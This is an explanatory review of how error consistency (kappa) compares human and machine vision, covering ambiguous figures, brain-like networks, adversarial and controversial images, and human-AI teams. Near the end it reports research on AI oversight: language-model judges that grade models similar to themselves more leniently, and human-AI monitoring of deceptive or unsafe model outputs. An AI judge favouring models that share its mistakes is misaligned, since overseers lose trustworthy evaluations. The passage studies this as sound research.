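The experimenters should first ask a separate group of people to name what they see in the figure. In *Rapid detection of social interactions is the result of domain general attentional processes* (2022), researchers planned to use a version of the duck-rabbit, but informal viewers thought the bird looked more like a seagull. If the only answers had been "duck" and "rabbit", people might have favoured "rabbit" for reasons unrelated to the ambiguity.

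In the main experiment, each person would see a figure for 200 to 500 milliseconds and report the first interpretation they saw. A short display leaves little time for eye movements or switching between interpretations. The order of the figures should be random, because what people see in one figure can affect how they see the next. Pictures with only one interpretation would show which people were paying attention and which models treat every familiar-looking picture as an illusion.

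Each person should also see every figure again in a later session. If people agree with their own earlier answers much more than with each other, they differ in stable ways. Wei and colleagues found signs of such differences with ambiguous digits. Training a separate network for each participant, as they did, could test whether people also differ this way on bistable figures.

The models would choose between the same two labels in both possible orders, and also with a blank picture.

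Suppose people say "duck" 80% of the time on half the figures and 20% of the time on the other half, and their answers are otherwise independent. Different observers would then compare with a typical person as follows.

| Observer | Agreement with a typical person | κ on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 68% | 0.36 |
| Model that always gives the most common human answer | 80% | 0.60 |
| Model that says "duck" at random half the time | 50% | 0 |
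| Model that always says "duck" | 50% | 0 |
| Model that always gives the less common human answer | 20% | −0.60 |

The random model matches people's overall preference exactly, since both label the figures "duck" half the time, but it agrees with their choices on individual figures only by chance. A hint about Easter could also make "rabbit" a more likely output, as it might for a person. Comparing overall preferences or the direction of shifts would therefore not reveal the mismatch on individual figures.

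The human ceiling in this example is κ = 0.36. With 300 figures, the 95% confidence interval for a single pair of people with that κ would be about 0.21 wide. The researchers should calculate κ separately for each degree of rotation, as they would for levels of distortion.

With these results, researchers could repeat the experiment with rotated figures and verbal hints, and measure how much each shifted the answers of people and models. To match people, a model would have to change its answers by a similar amount on the same figures.

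## What shared errors show about internal representations

If people agree with each other much more than a model of similar accuracy agrees with them, the model probably works differently. High agreement is weaker evidence that the model works as people do, because different processes can fail on the same images. To learn more, researchers have compared evidence from inside networks and brains, and have designed images that make competing models disagree.

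Geirhos and colleagues use sorting algorithms to explain why similar errors are a necessary but not sufficient condition for two observers to share a strategy. Quicksort picks one item from a list, separates the smaller items from the larger ones, and sorts each group in the same way. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. Both return the same sorted list, so their output can't show which of them produced it. A procedure that shuffles the list usually returns something different, so its output is usually enough to tell it apart from the other two.

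The same paper also describes a κ above 0 as a sign of similar strategies, which is a stronger claim than this argument supports. A positive κ shows only that the two observers' errors are related, possibly because of the images themselves.

### Shared errors without a shared strategy

Some images are hard for almost any system. If a photograph is so dark that the object barely differs from the background, a person and a network may both fail to identify it, even if they process recognisable images in very different ways.

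Similar filtering of the input can also produce shared errors. Blurring the images raised OpenCLIP's error consistency (κ) with people, although the network itself had not changed. Training on the same data can have the same effect, since networks of different designs make many of the same errors after training on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues also cite evidence that networks of the same design often differ substantially internally if their training started from different random values.

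A less obvious cause of high error consistency is a shared preference for certain answers. If a set has ten images from each of 16 categories and two networks label every image a clock, both are right on the ten clocks and wrong on the other 150 images. Their κ is therefore 1, even though neither has recognised anything.

Xu and colleagues infer that people share more visual features with each other than with models, because κ is higher between people. That is plausible, but people also have similar eyes, experience and guessing habits. κ can't separate the effects of these from the effects of the features people use to recognise an object.

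### Different errors despite a shared strategy

Two observers with the same strategy can still make different errors, because people lose concentration or press the wrong button. If two people share a strategy that gives the right answer on 80% of images, but each misses a random 10% of the images and guesses among 16 categories on those, their κ falls from 1 to 0.65.

The human ceiling allows for this, since it would itself be only 0.65 in such a group.

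However, a model that uses the same strategy as people but never lapses should exceed the human ceiling. In the example, its κ with each person would be 0.79. Reaching the ceiling therefore doesn't prove that a model shares the human strategy, even if we set aside the other causes of shared errors.

Lapses can also raise κ if they happen at the same point in an experiment. People may make more errors towards the end because they are tired. If everyone sees the images in the same order, they will tend to fail on the same late images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend a different random order for each participant to avoid this.

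### A network designed to resemble the brain

CORnet-S was an important test of whether a more brain-like network makes more human-like errors. Its designers modelled it on the ventral visual stream, the brain areas that primates use to recognise objects. Unlike ResNet-50, it has recurrent connections, which let it process an image repeatedly. It had a leading score on Brain-Score, and its designers called it the best current model of the ventral stream. It also captured differences between images in how long monkeys' brains took to identify the object.

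Geirhos and colleagues tested CORnet-S on their cue-conflict images. Its κ with people was 0.066, compared with 0.068 for ResNet-50 and 0.331 between pairs of people. The κ between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 was 0.711. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that CORnet-S probably uses a very different strategy from the human brain, and that recurrent connections don't necessarily change a network's behaviour.

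The low κ with people is weak evidence for the first conclusion. CORnet-S gave the shape answer on only 18% of the images, the same as ResNet-50, so its κ had the same low cap. The model's texture bias is better evidence, because it shows that CORnet-S lacked an important feature of human recognition despite its high Brain-Score.

The κ of 0.711 is more informative because the two networks were equally accurate. But both were trained on ImageNet, which may explain much of their agreement. The result shows that recurrent connections and a high Brain-Score weren't enough to produce human-like answers, but not that the two networks process images the same way.

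### Comparing graded evidence

κ treats a confident right answer and a lucky guess as the same result. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, compare the strength of the evidence behind each answer. Their method comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that an observer choosing between two categories reduces each image to a single number, the decision variable. If the number is above a certain criterion, the observer answers "car", and otherwise "chair".

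Decision variable correlation (DVC) measures whether these numbers rise and fall together in two observers. The researchers calculate it as follows:

1. They record the activity that each image produces in a monkey's neurons or in the last layer of a network before its output.
2. They summarise this activity in 25 dimensions, so that networks of different sizes are comparable.
3. For each pair of categories, they find the direction that best separates the two. An image's position along it is its decision variable.
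4. They correlate the two observers' decision variables separately within each category, then average over all the pairs.

The third step uses linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method. Correlating within categories tests whether the car that looks most like a chair to one observer also looks most like a chair to the other. If the categories were pooled, any two observers that can tell cars from chairs would have a high correlation.

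Noise in the recordings lowers the correlation, so the researchers split each observer's neurons or network units into two halves and calculate

corrected DVC = (correlation between observers) / √(r₁ × r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations between the two halves of each observer. If the correlation between observers is 0.30 and the halves correlate at 0.50 and 0.72, the corrected value is 0.30 / 0.60, or 0.50.

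Qian and colleagues used recordings from two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images of objects in eight categories, such as cars, fruits and faces. The recordings included 100 neurons per monkey from V4 and IT, two areas of the ventral visual stream.

| Compared with the monkeys | Average DVC |
|---|---|
| The other monkey | 0.57 |
| 43 networks trained on ImageNet | 0.29 |
| 9 networks trained to resist misleading pixel changes | 0.27 |
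| 13 networks trained on larger datasets | 0.24 |

Among the 43 ImageNet networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy had a lower DVC with the monkeys (a correlation of −0.70). The same trend appeared in recordings from a third monkey.

The researchers also calculated the DVC between the monkeys and the images' raw pixels, and got 0.15 for one monkey and 0.20 for the other. Pixels involve no visual processing, so some of the similarity between networks and monkeys may come from simple properties of the images, such as an object's outline against the background.

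#### Why the results differ from those for κ

In the 2020 experiments with altered images, networks agreed with each other more than people did. Qian and colleagues did not find this pattern when they compared networks with monkeys. They used a newly trained classifier to turn neural or network activity into answers, and κ averaged 0.23 between networks, 0.22 between the monkeys and 0.13 between networks and monkeys.

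They give two reasons for the difference. The first is the gap in accuracy between people and networks in the earlier data, which kept κ low. The limit they derive depends only on the size of the gap, d:

κ ≤ (1 − d)² / (1 + d²)

This limit is looser than the exact one (0.62 instead of 0.58 for accuracies of 75% and 55%) because it assumes that one accuracy is as far above 50% as the other is below it.

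The second reason is decoder bias. On line drawings, averaging the probabilities within each of the 16 categories made the networks choose some categories far too often. This can raise κ, as it did for the two networks that always answered "clock". When Qian and colleagues instead trained a classifier on the networks' internal activity, accuracy rose, the bias shrank and κ between networks fell significantly.

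A new classifier, though, learns from labelled line drawings, which the original networks never did, so the experiment then measures what information a network contains rather than how the network would have answered. Averaging the probabilities is closer to the network's own behaviour, including its biases. DVC avoids bias because shifting the criterion doesn't change the correlation, but it also depends on a new classifier.

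By both DVC and κ, networks are only a little over half as similar to the monkeys as the two monkeys are to each other. Larger training sets raised κ with people for most models in the 2021 benchmark but didn't raise DVC with monkeys. Qian and colleagues suggest that the rise in κ came from better accuracy on distorted images. That may be right, but the two results also involve different species and different images.

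The monkeys only looked at the pictures, so a classifier inferred their "decisions" from the activity of 100 neurons. With two animals in the main dataset, 0.57 is also a very uncertain estimate of how similar monkeys are to each other.

### Similar representations and similar errors

If similar internal representations led to similar errors, models whose representations are more like the brain's should also make more human-like errors. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, using data from Brain-Score. Brain-Score's neural measures show how well a network's activity predicts recordings from the primate brain, and its behavioural measures include error consistency.

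Across 80 models and 69 measures, the average correlation between two measures was only 0.198. Behavioural measures mostly agreed with each other, especially if they used the same images, but correlations between neural and behavioural measures were low and sometimes negative. The two models with the highest overall scores ranked 71st and 75th on the neural measures. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues had found at most a weak relationship between error consistency (κ) and six Brain-Score measures.

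Ahlert and colleagues conclude that similarity to human vision has several dimensions, assuming that all the measures are sound. Noise could also explain some of the low correlations. Small differences in κ are often due to chance, and a measure that can't reliably rank models can't correlate strongly with anything else.

Changing a network directly gives better evidence of how representations affect behaviour than correlations across models do. Qian and colleagues cite an experiment in which Joel Dapello and others trained networks to match recordings from monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex, and the networks' behaviour became more like people's. So representations can affect behaviour in the expected way, even though a model's match to neural recordings is a poor predictor of its errors.

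Inferring representations from behaviour is harder if researchers first adjust the model to fit people's choices. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025), researchers transformed the features of several networks to predict which of three objects people would call the odd one out. They compared how each network represented the similarities among 1,854 images. The correlations between networks were typically between 0.2 and 0.5 before the adjustment and much higher afterwards, so the adjustment had removed many of the differences the researchers might have wanted to study. A model that predicts people's choices well after such fitting may have represented the images quite differently before it.

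### Images built to fool networks

Agreement also depends on which answers people can choose from, as a dispute over fooling images showed. These images are abstract patterns that a network confidently classifies as familiar objects. One network classified a set of red lines as a baseball. The researchers who made many of these images had called them "totally unrecognizable to human eyes".

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed 200 people 48 fooling images, each with the network's label and a random label from another image, and asked which one the machine had chosen. People picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In another experiment, people saw all 48 labels at once and said what each image looked like, and 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than expected by chance.

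Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data. Zhou and Firestone had counted everyone with at least two matches as agreeing with the network, plus half of those with exactly one. With 48 labels, a person guessing at random would match the network about once, so this method would count about 45% of guessers as agreeing. The average person matched the network on only about 10% of the images, against 2% by chance. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched it on half of the images.

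Dujmović and colleagues then offered people four labels for each of ten images and varied the three that competed with the network's label. When the other three were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the other three also fitted the image, this fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. For example, the network classified a glowing orange curve as a volcano, and the competing labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The drop suggests that people had used simple features such as colour to rule out unsuitable labels, without seeing a volcano.

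Agreement also depended on the choice of image. For the same ten categories, it was well above chance on images selected as good examples and below chance on images selected as poor ones. It was at chance on images resembling television static that the researchers generated themselves. Even when at least nine out of ten networks gave an image the same label, people chose that label less often than chance if the alternatives were competitive.

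In his published peer review of the paper by Dujmović and colleagues, Firestone objected that he and Zhou had tested whether people agreed with the network at all, while the new analysis measured how much they agreed. He and Zhou had claimed only that the images weren't totally unrecognisable, and average agreement in their experiments was still above chance. He also pointed out that Dujmović and colleagues had selected competing labels that looked right to them, so it was unsurprising that other people chose those labels.

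The two sets of results are compatible. People can see some of the features that lead a network to its label, but those features are rarely enough for people to choose that label over good alternatives. The reviewers also asked whether two networks trained on different images would agree on such patterns. If the networks didn't agree, chance-level agreement between people and a network would not show that people and networks see in fundamentally different ways.

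The same problem can affect κ. If the 16 categories in the standard experiment included "wolf" and "fox" as well as "dog", a person and a model that now both answer "dog" might give different answers. When the categories are few and very different, two observers may agree even if what they see is only roughly similar.

### Images on which models must disagree

Ordinary photographs don't distinguish well between good models, because the models usually all give the same answers as people. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) generated images on which two models disagree. If one model classifies an image as a 3 and another classifies it as a 7, a person's answer must contradict at least one of them.

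To find such an image, the researchers start with random noise and change the pixels step by step to increase a controversy score. In its simplest form, the score for an image x is

c(x) = min{P_A(3 | x), P_B(7 | x)}

where P_A and P_B are the probabilities from models A and B. If model A gives 90% to "3" and model B gives 60% to "7", the score is 0.60. Using the smaller number means that both models must be confident for the score to be high. The full version also requires each model to reject the other's answer, and the researchers kept only images with a score of at least 0.75.

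The researchers tested nine models that recognize handwritten digits on 720 such images and 100 ordinary digits. Thirty people rated how likely each image was to contain each digit, which let them report seeing several digits or none. They then correlated these ratings with the probabilities the models assigned to each digit.

Two discriminative models, which learn only to assign labels, often disagreed confidently about patterns in which people saw no digit, which was evidence against both models. A generative model best predicted people's ratings over the whole set. In a second experiment, with small photographs, the best model combined generative and discriminative training. No model in either experiment predicted people's responses as well as other people's responses did.

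The rankings changed with the type of image. On ordinary digits, discriminative models predicted people's responses better than the generative model did. On the controversial photographs alone, the combined model was not significantly better than networks trained to resist misleading pixel changes. The advantage of generative training is therefore less general than the overall rankings suggest.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) applied the method to four of the strongest networks trained to resist such changes. They used an image generator instead of random noise, which gave images people could classify consistently. Sixty people judged 1,008 images in total, choosing between the two labels that a pair of networks disagreed on.

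Each network predicted between 48.6% and 51.3% of people's choices, while the majority answer of other people predicted at least 85%. The average of about 50% is unavoidable, because every answer agrees with exactly one network in the pair. However, no network did clearly better than the others. A network whose category boundaries matched people's would have outperformed all the others and come close to 85%.

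Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust networks that they hadn't used to make the images. These networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% between pairs of people. This is a fairer estimate because nothing forces the average to 50%. Agreement is probably still lower than it would be on ordinary images, because each image was designed to mislead at least one robust network, and Qian and colleagues found that robust networks are unusually similar to each other.

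Controversial images can also test representations more directly. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) compared how six models represented the similarity of faces. Layers from different models often made similar predictions about which faces would look alike when the faces were chosen randomly, but every layer's predictions were clearly distinct from those of every other model when the faces were chosen to make the models disagree. The researchers compared only the order of the predicted similarities with people's judgements, so they didn't have to adjust the models to fit those judgements first.

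## Whether agreement with people is a good benchmark target

Whether a model should share people's errors depends on what the model is for. Scientists who model human vision need it to, because those errors are part of what they want to explain. Designers who use a model in place of human viewers, for example to check whether people can read a chart, also need it to. People who need a classifier to give correct answers would mostly be better off if it didn't share human errors.

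### Science, stand-ins and classifiers

Suppose most people who glimpse a blurred photograph of a bear call it a dog, while a model correctly answers "bear". A vision scientist would see that as a flaw in the model, because it must have used the image differently from people, but a ranger who uses the model to count bears would be happy with the correct answer.

In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish between human-level systems, which match or exceed people's accuracy, and human-like systems, which also show errors, uncertainty and disagreement similar to people's. They accept that copying human errors can be counterproductive on tasks with an objective standard of correctness, such as proving theorems. Recognising the bear also has an objective standard if the aim is to know whether a bear was there.

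According to *More Accurate, Less Human*, models already stand in for human viewers when they caption charts, recommend designs and screen them. People can separate only about 6 to 12 colour-coded groups of points in a chart, so a model that correctly counts 15 would approve a chart that its readers can't use. No family of models reproduced this limit in the paper's counting task.

A high κ on silhouettes wouldn't help the designer much, because models' rankings agreed only weakly across the paper's four tasks. DINOv2, a network trained without labels, had the most human-like colour judgements of the models that don't answer in text, but was only average at choosing the odd object out. The designer therefore needs to test a stand-in on the task it will do. Even the colour tests used isolated marks and fields of points, without the axes and legends of a real chart.

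### Benchmarks without human answers

Many benchmarks described as tests of human-like ability contain a label for each question but no record of how people answer. Ying and colleagues argue that a claim of human-likeness needs data on people's answers, including their errors and uncertainty.

To show why, they took 30 questions from each of nine text benchmarks, on subjects such as irony, morality and other people's beliefs, and asked 117 people to answer them. On average, people's answers matched the official label only 69.7% of the time. Agreement was 88% on simple ethical questions but 45% on whether a remark was supportive, where guessing would give 50%. One of these remarks was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The official label was "unsupportive", but people rated it 69 on average, on a scale from 0 (unsupportive) to 100 (supportive).

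These figures don't apply to photographs, since Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective tasks. The low agreement also doesn't prove that the labels are wrong, because a remark is hard to judge without the rest of its conversation, and people may have understood "supportive" differently from whoever wrote the labels. But a model that matched every label on the support questions would not be answering like these participants.

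The researchers also asked people how confident they were, which vote counts don't measure. Their example is The Dress, a photograph in which some people see a blue and black dress and others see a white and gold one. The votes are divided, so their entropy is high, but each person is quite sure of what they see. A model that gives each answer a probability of 50% would match the group's votes but not any individual's confidence.

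### Failures that people can anticipate

Human-like errors could make a model easier to work with. Ying and colleagues argue that people can better predict what a system will do if it behaves as they would. For instance, if a car's camera system had trouble in the same conditions as human eyes, its driver would know to watch more closely in fog.

People can anticipate some of the networks' failures. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, showed people pairs of ImageNet photographs, one that networks consistently classified correctly and one that they consistently got wrong. People were right 81% of the time about which photograph was easier for the networks, compared with 50% by chance. Individual scores ranged from 72% to 89%.

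This only indirectly supports making errors more human-like. The experiment didn't compare networks with more and less human-like errors, and it left out the photographs on which networks disagreed, where their answers are presumably harder to predict. A direct test would ask people to predict the failures of each of two equally accurate models with different κ values.

A model that can identify the images people find ambiguous could also refer them to a person for review. Singh and Pakrashi point out that if a model is uncertain about an image people find easy, a reviewer wastes a little time, but an image that divides people goes unchecked if the model is confident about it. The second mismatch was more common among the networks they tested.

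This is probably the best reason for wanting a dependable classifier to resemble people, but it concerns uncertainty, which κ doesn't measure. A classifier can predict that people would disagree about an image and still label it correctly.

### Errors that neither observer corrects

If a person and a model fail on the same images, neither can correct the other. κ determines how often this happens. When both are wrong on a share q of images, 1 − c_exp equals 2q(1 − q), so the covariance formula for κ gives

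share that both get wrong = q² + κq(1 − q)

The following table assumes that a person and a model are each wrong on 10% of images. The last column gives the accuracy of a perfect referee, who picks the right answer whenever either one gives it.

| κ | Both wrong | Only one wrong | Accuracy with a perfect referee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

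Disagreement between a person and a model is a useful warning even when there is no known correct answer to check against. With only two possible answers, they disagree when one is wrong, but not when both are. If each is 90% accurate, disagreement would reveal 90% of the model's errors at a κ of 0, 45% at 0.5 and none at 1. With 16 categories, they may also disagree when both are wrong, so a high κ is most dangerous if they tend to give the same wrong answer.

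Rewarding κ can also penalise a better classifier. If the model is wrong on 1% of images and the person on 10%, their κ can't exceed 0.17, even if the person misses every image that the model misses. A model that copied all the person's errors would have a κ of 1 and be wrong ten times as often. (The Pareto frontier for model-vs-human has the same cause.)

### Teams of people and models

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) measured how much people and networks gain from making different errors. They collected answers from 145 people and five convolutional networks on 4,800 noisy images, then used a statistical model to combine the answers of two observers at a time and estimate how strongly the evidence behind those answers was correlated. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to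 0.75 between two networks.

In their model, pairing two equally able observers multiplies the strength of the evidence by

√(2 / (1 + ρ))

where ρ is the correlation. A person and a network with a ρ of 0.4 gain about 20%, while two people with a ρ of 0.7 gain about 8%. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that AI advice should be as independent of human judgement as possible, and they note that scientists who model human vision want the opposite.

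Independence matters less if one observer is much better than the other. When the gap is large enough, a higher correlation can even help, because the statistical model can use the weaker observer to estimate and remove the noise the two observers share.

Different errors are useful only if there's some way to tell who is right. On the noisiest images, pairs of a person and a network reached 74.8% accuracy when the model combining their answers used how confident both were and which categories each tended to confuse. Without that information, they reached 63.6%.

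Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found this much harder on realistic tasks, such as spotting deception or an unsafe plan in a model's output. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. The most common answer among three people was right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items, so a method that always chose the right answer when they disagreed would reach 78.0%. These figures give a κ of about 0.39.

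The researchers tried to get closer to 78.0% by choosing between the person's answer and the model's according to how confident each was. Across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings, even the best rule for each combination did 0.3 percentage points worse, on average, than the better of the person and the model alone.

Showing people the model's suggestions may create shared errors. On the items that Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% when they saw three candidate answers from the model. Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't prove the suggestions caused the drop.

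People may also mistake agreement with a model for independent confirmation, which *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes as correlation neglect. If a person and a model are each 90% accurate on questions with two possible answers, the answers they agree on are right 98.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 94.0% of the time at a κ of 0.5. A person who ignores the overlap in errors would therefore underestimate the risk of error by a factor of five.

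In a theoretical analysis, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) finds that AI advice helps such a person over a narrower range of AI accuracy as the overlap grows. The AI has to be more accurate before its advice helps, and using the AI alone becomes the better option at a lower accuracy. The best case for the person is when the AI's errors are negatively correlated with their own, which is the reverse of a high κ. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that a decision maker can then adopt a strategy that is guaranteed to improve the expected result.

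The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* found that people and AI together did not, on average, outperform the better of the two alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same 74 studies and found tentative evidence that these teams did better when people learned afterwards whether their answers were right. Explanations from the AI were associated with better teamwork when people also got this feedback, and with worse teamwork when they didn't.

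Some agreement may still be useful because it builds trust. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) assumes that people follow their own judgement when they feel confident and may take advice when they don't. The more often a model contradicts them on images they feel confident about, the less often they follow it on images they are unsure about.

Suppose a person is right on 60% of the images they are unsure about, and a model is right on 90% of them. If the model contradicts the person on 20% of the images they are confident about, the person follows its advice on 80% of the unsure ones and reaches 84% accuracy there. If it never contradicts them on the images they are confident about, they always follow its advice on the unsure ones and reach 90%.

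Amin and colleagues therefore trained one model to agree with people where they are confident and another to be right where they are unsure, and switched between the two. On an image benchmark built from data on real people's accuracy and confidence, this raised team accuracy by up to 9% compared with a standard model. However, they assume that confident people ignore advice, so that agreeing with a confident mistake does no harm. In practice, a model that disagreed might have made the person look again.

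### Similar models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models to mark other models' answers. Goel and colleagues tested whether these judges are more lenient towards models that make the same mistakes they do. Nine judges marked 39 models' answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. The researchers measured the similarity between judges and models separately, using multiple-choice versions of the questions.

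All nine judge models gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. The higher marks were partly deserved, because the more similar models were often more accurate. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice questions (51% compared with 41%).

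A larger model trained on labels from a smaller one also improved more on tasks where the two made different mistakes. Among 130 language models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike, so relying on models to check each other may become less safe as they improve. These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that proving causation would require making a model less similar to others without making it worse.

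A person who checks a model with human-like errors would probably tend to accept the mistakes they would have made themselves. Training many models towards one human error pattern could also make the models more alike. Two models that each had a κ of 1 with the same person would have a κ of 1 with each other, but if each had a κ of 0.4 with that person, they could still have few errors in common.

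### Scores that reward the wrong thing

Optimising κ directly may teach a model to be wrong. For example, *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* trained a filter and tested it on the same images. The training rewarded a wrong answer on every image that the ideal observer, the one with the highest possible κ, got wrong. This was a reasonable way to explore which filters raise κ, but it would be a bad way to build a classifier.

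A high κ can also come from images that are very easy or very hard. Meding and colleagues tested eleven very different models, including CLIP and a vision transformer, on ImageNet photographs. Nearly all the models were right on 46.0% of the photographs, and nearly all were wrong on another 11.5%. Suppose two observers are both right on the first group, both wrong on the second, and answer the remaining 42.5% independently, each getting half of them right. Their κ would be 0.52, even though they would agree on that remaining 42.5% only by chance.

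When Meding and colleagues removed the easiest and hardest photographs, κ between many networks fell close to 0. They attribute the earlier agreement to the mixture of easy and hard photographs. That's plausible, but removing photographs on which the networks agree itself lowers κ. With only two networks, this selection would leave only photographs on which they disagreed. A fairer test would use one set of networks to select the photographs and a different set to calculate κ.

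### Whose answers set the standard

The human reference often comes from a small and unusual group. Ollikka and colleagues tested 24 students in Finland on rotated objects, all aged 19 to 54 with normal or corrected vision. Most distortions in model-vs-human had even fewer participants. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* reports that those participants received €10 an hour or course credit, plus up to €15 for high accuracy. Their answers show what people can do when they try hard, which may differ from what a casual viewer does. Participant payments totalled €647.50, so cost alone needn't prevent larger studies.

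Experience can change what people recognise. *Cultural Differences in Perceptual Reorganization in US and Pirahã Adults* (Yoon, Witthoft and colleagues, 2014) used photographs reduced to patches of pure black and white. These pictures can look meaningless until a cue, such as the original photograph, reveals the object. US adults then recognise it automatically. Adults from the Pirahã, a hunter-gatherer people with little exposure to modern visual media, did not show this change.

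Similar differences occur with illusions. *Cross‐cultural differences in object recognition* describes early 20th-century research in which people from India and the Torres Strait Islands were more susceptible than English participants to one line-length illusion and less susceptible to another. If recognizing silhouettes also depends on familiarity with pictures, the human ceiling would probably be lower for a more varied group, and a model that matches students might not match other viewers.

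People also differ by age. In *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood*, children aged four and five looked for parts of an object in black-and-white pictures after a cue. When asked to find a hat, many chose a hat-shaped patch in the wrong place. But some differences between people are small compared with the difference between people and models. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) compared children, adults and neural networks on distorted images and concluded that children resemble adults and not large networks.

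The human standard also depends on viewing time. Answers people give after seeing an image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, are the right reference for a model of rapid recognition, but people usually look at a chart for several seconds. It makes even less sense for a classifier to copy mistakes that people would correct with a second look. With rotated objects, most of the errors people made after 150 milliseconds disappeared when they had unlimited time.

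### When a κ score is informative

For a dependable classifier, κ is useful mainly for choosing who or what should check its answers. Among reviewers of similar accuracy, the one whose κ with the classifier is lowest will usually catch the most errors. This holds only if the reviewer doesn't see the classifier's answer first, because it may draw them towards the same mistake.

For a scientific model or a stand-in for people, the human ceiling has to come from people like those the model is meant to represent. They should see the same images as the model, for a suitable length of time, and choose from the same answers. There should be enough people to show whether the ceiling depends on a few individuals, and at least some should repeat the test to show how consistent each person's answers are.

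The model's accuracy should be close to people's at each level of difficulty. Where it isn't, researchers should also report p_copy and the highest possible κ. They need enough images for a narrow confidence interval, and should set some aside until they have chosen the model, the blur and any other settings.

Error consistency (κ) shows only whether the model fails on the same images as people. A chart designer also needs to know how viewers will misread a chart, which requires comparing the model's wrong answers with theirs. If the chart supports two reasonable readings, neither is an error, and the designer needs to know how many viewers will choose each one.
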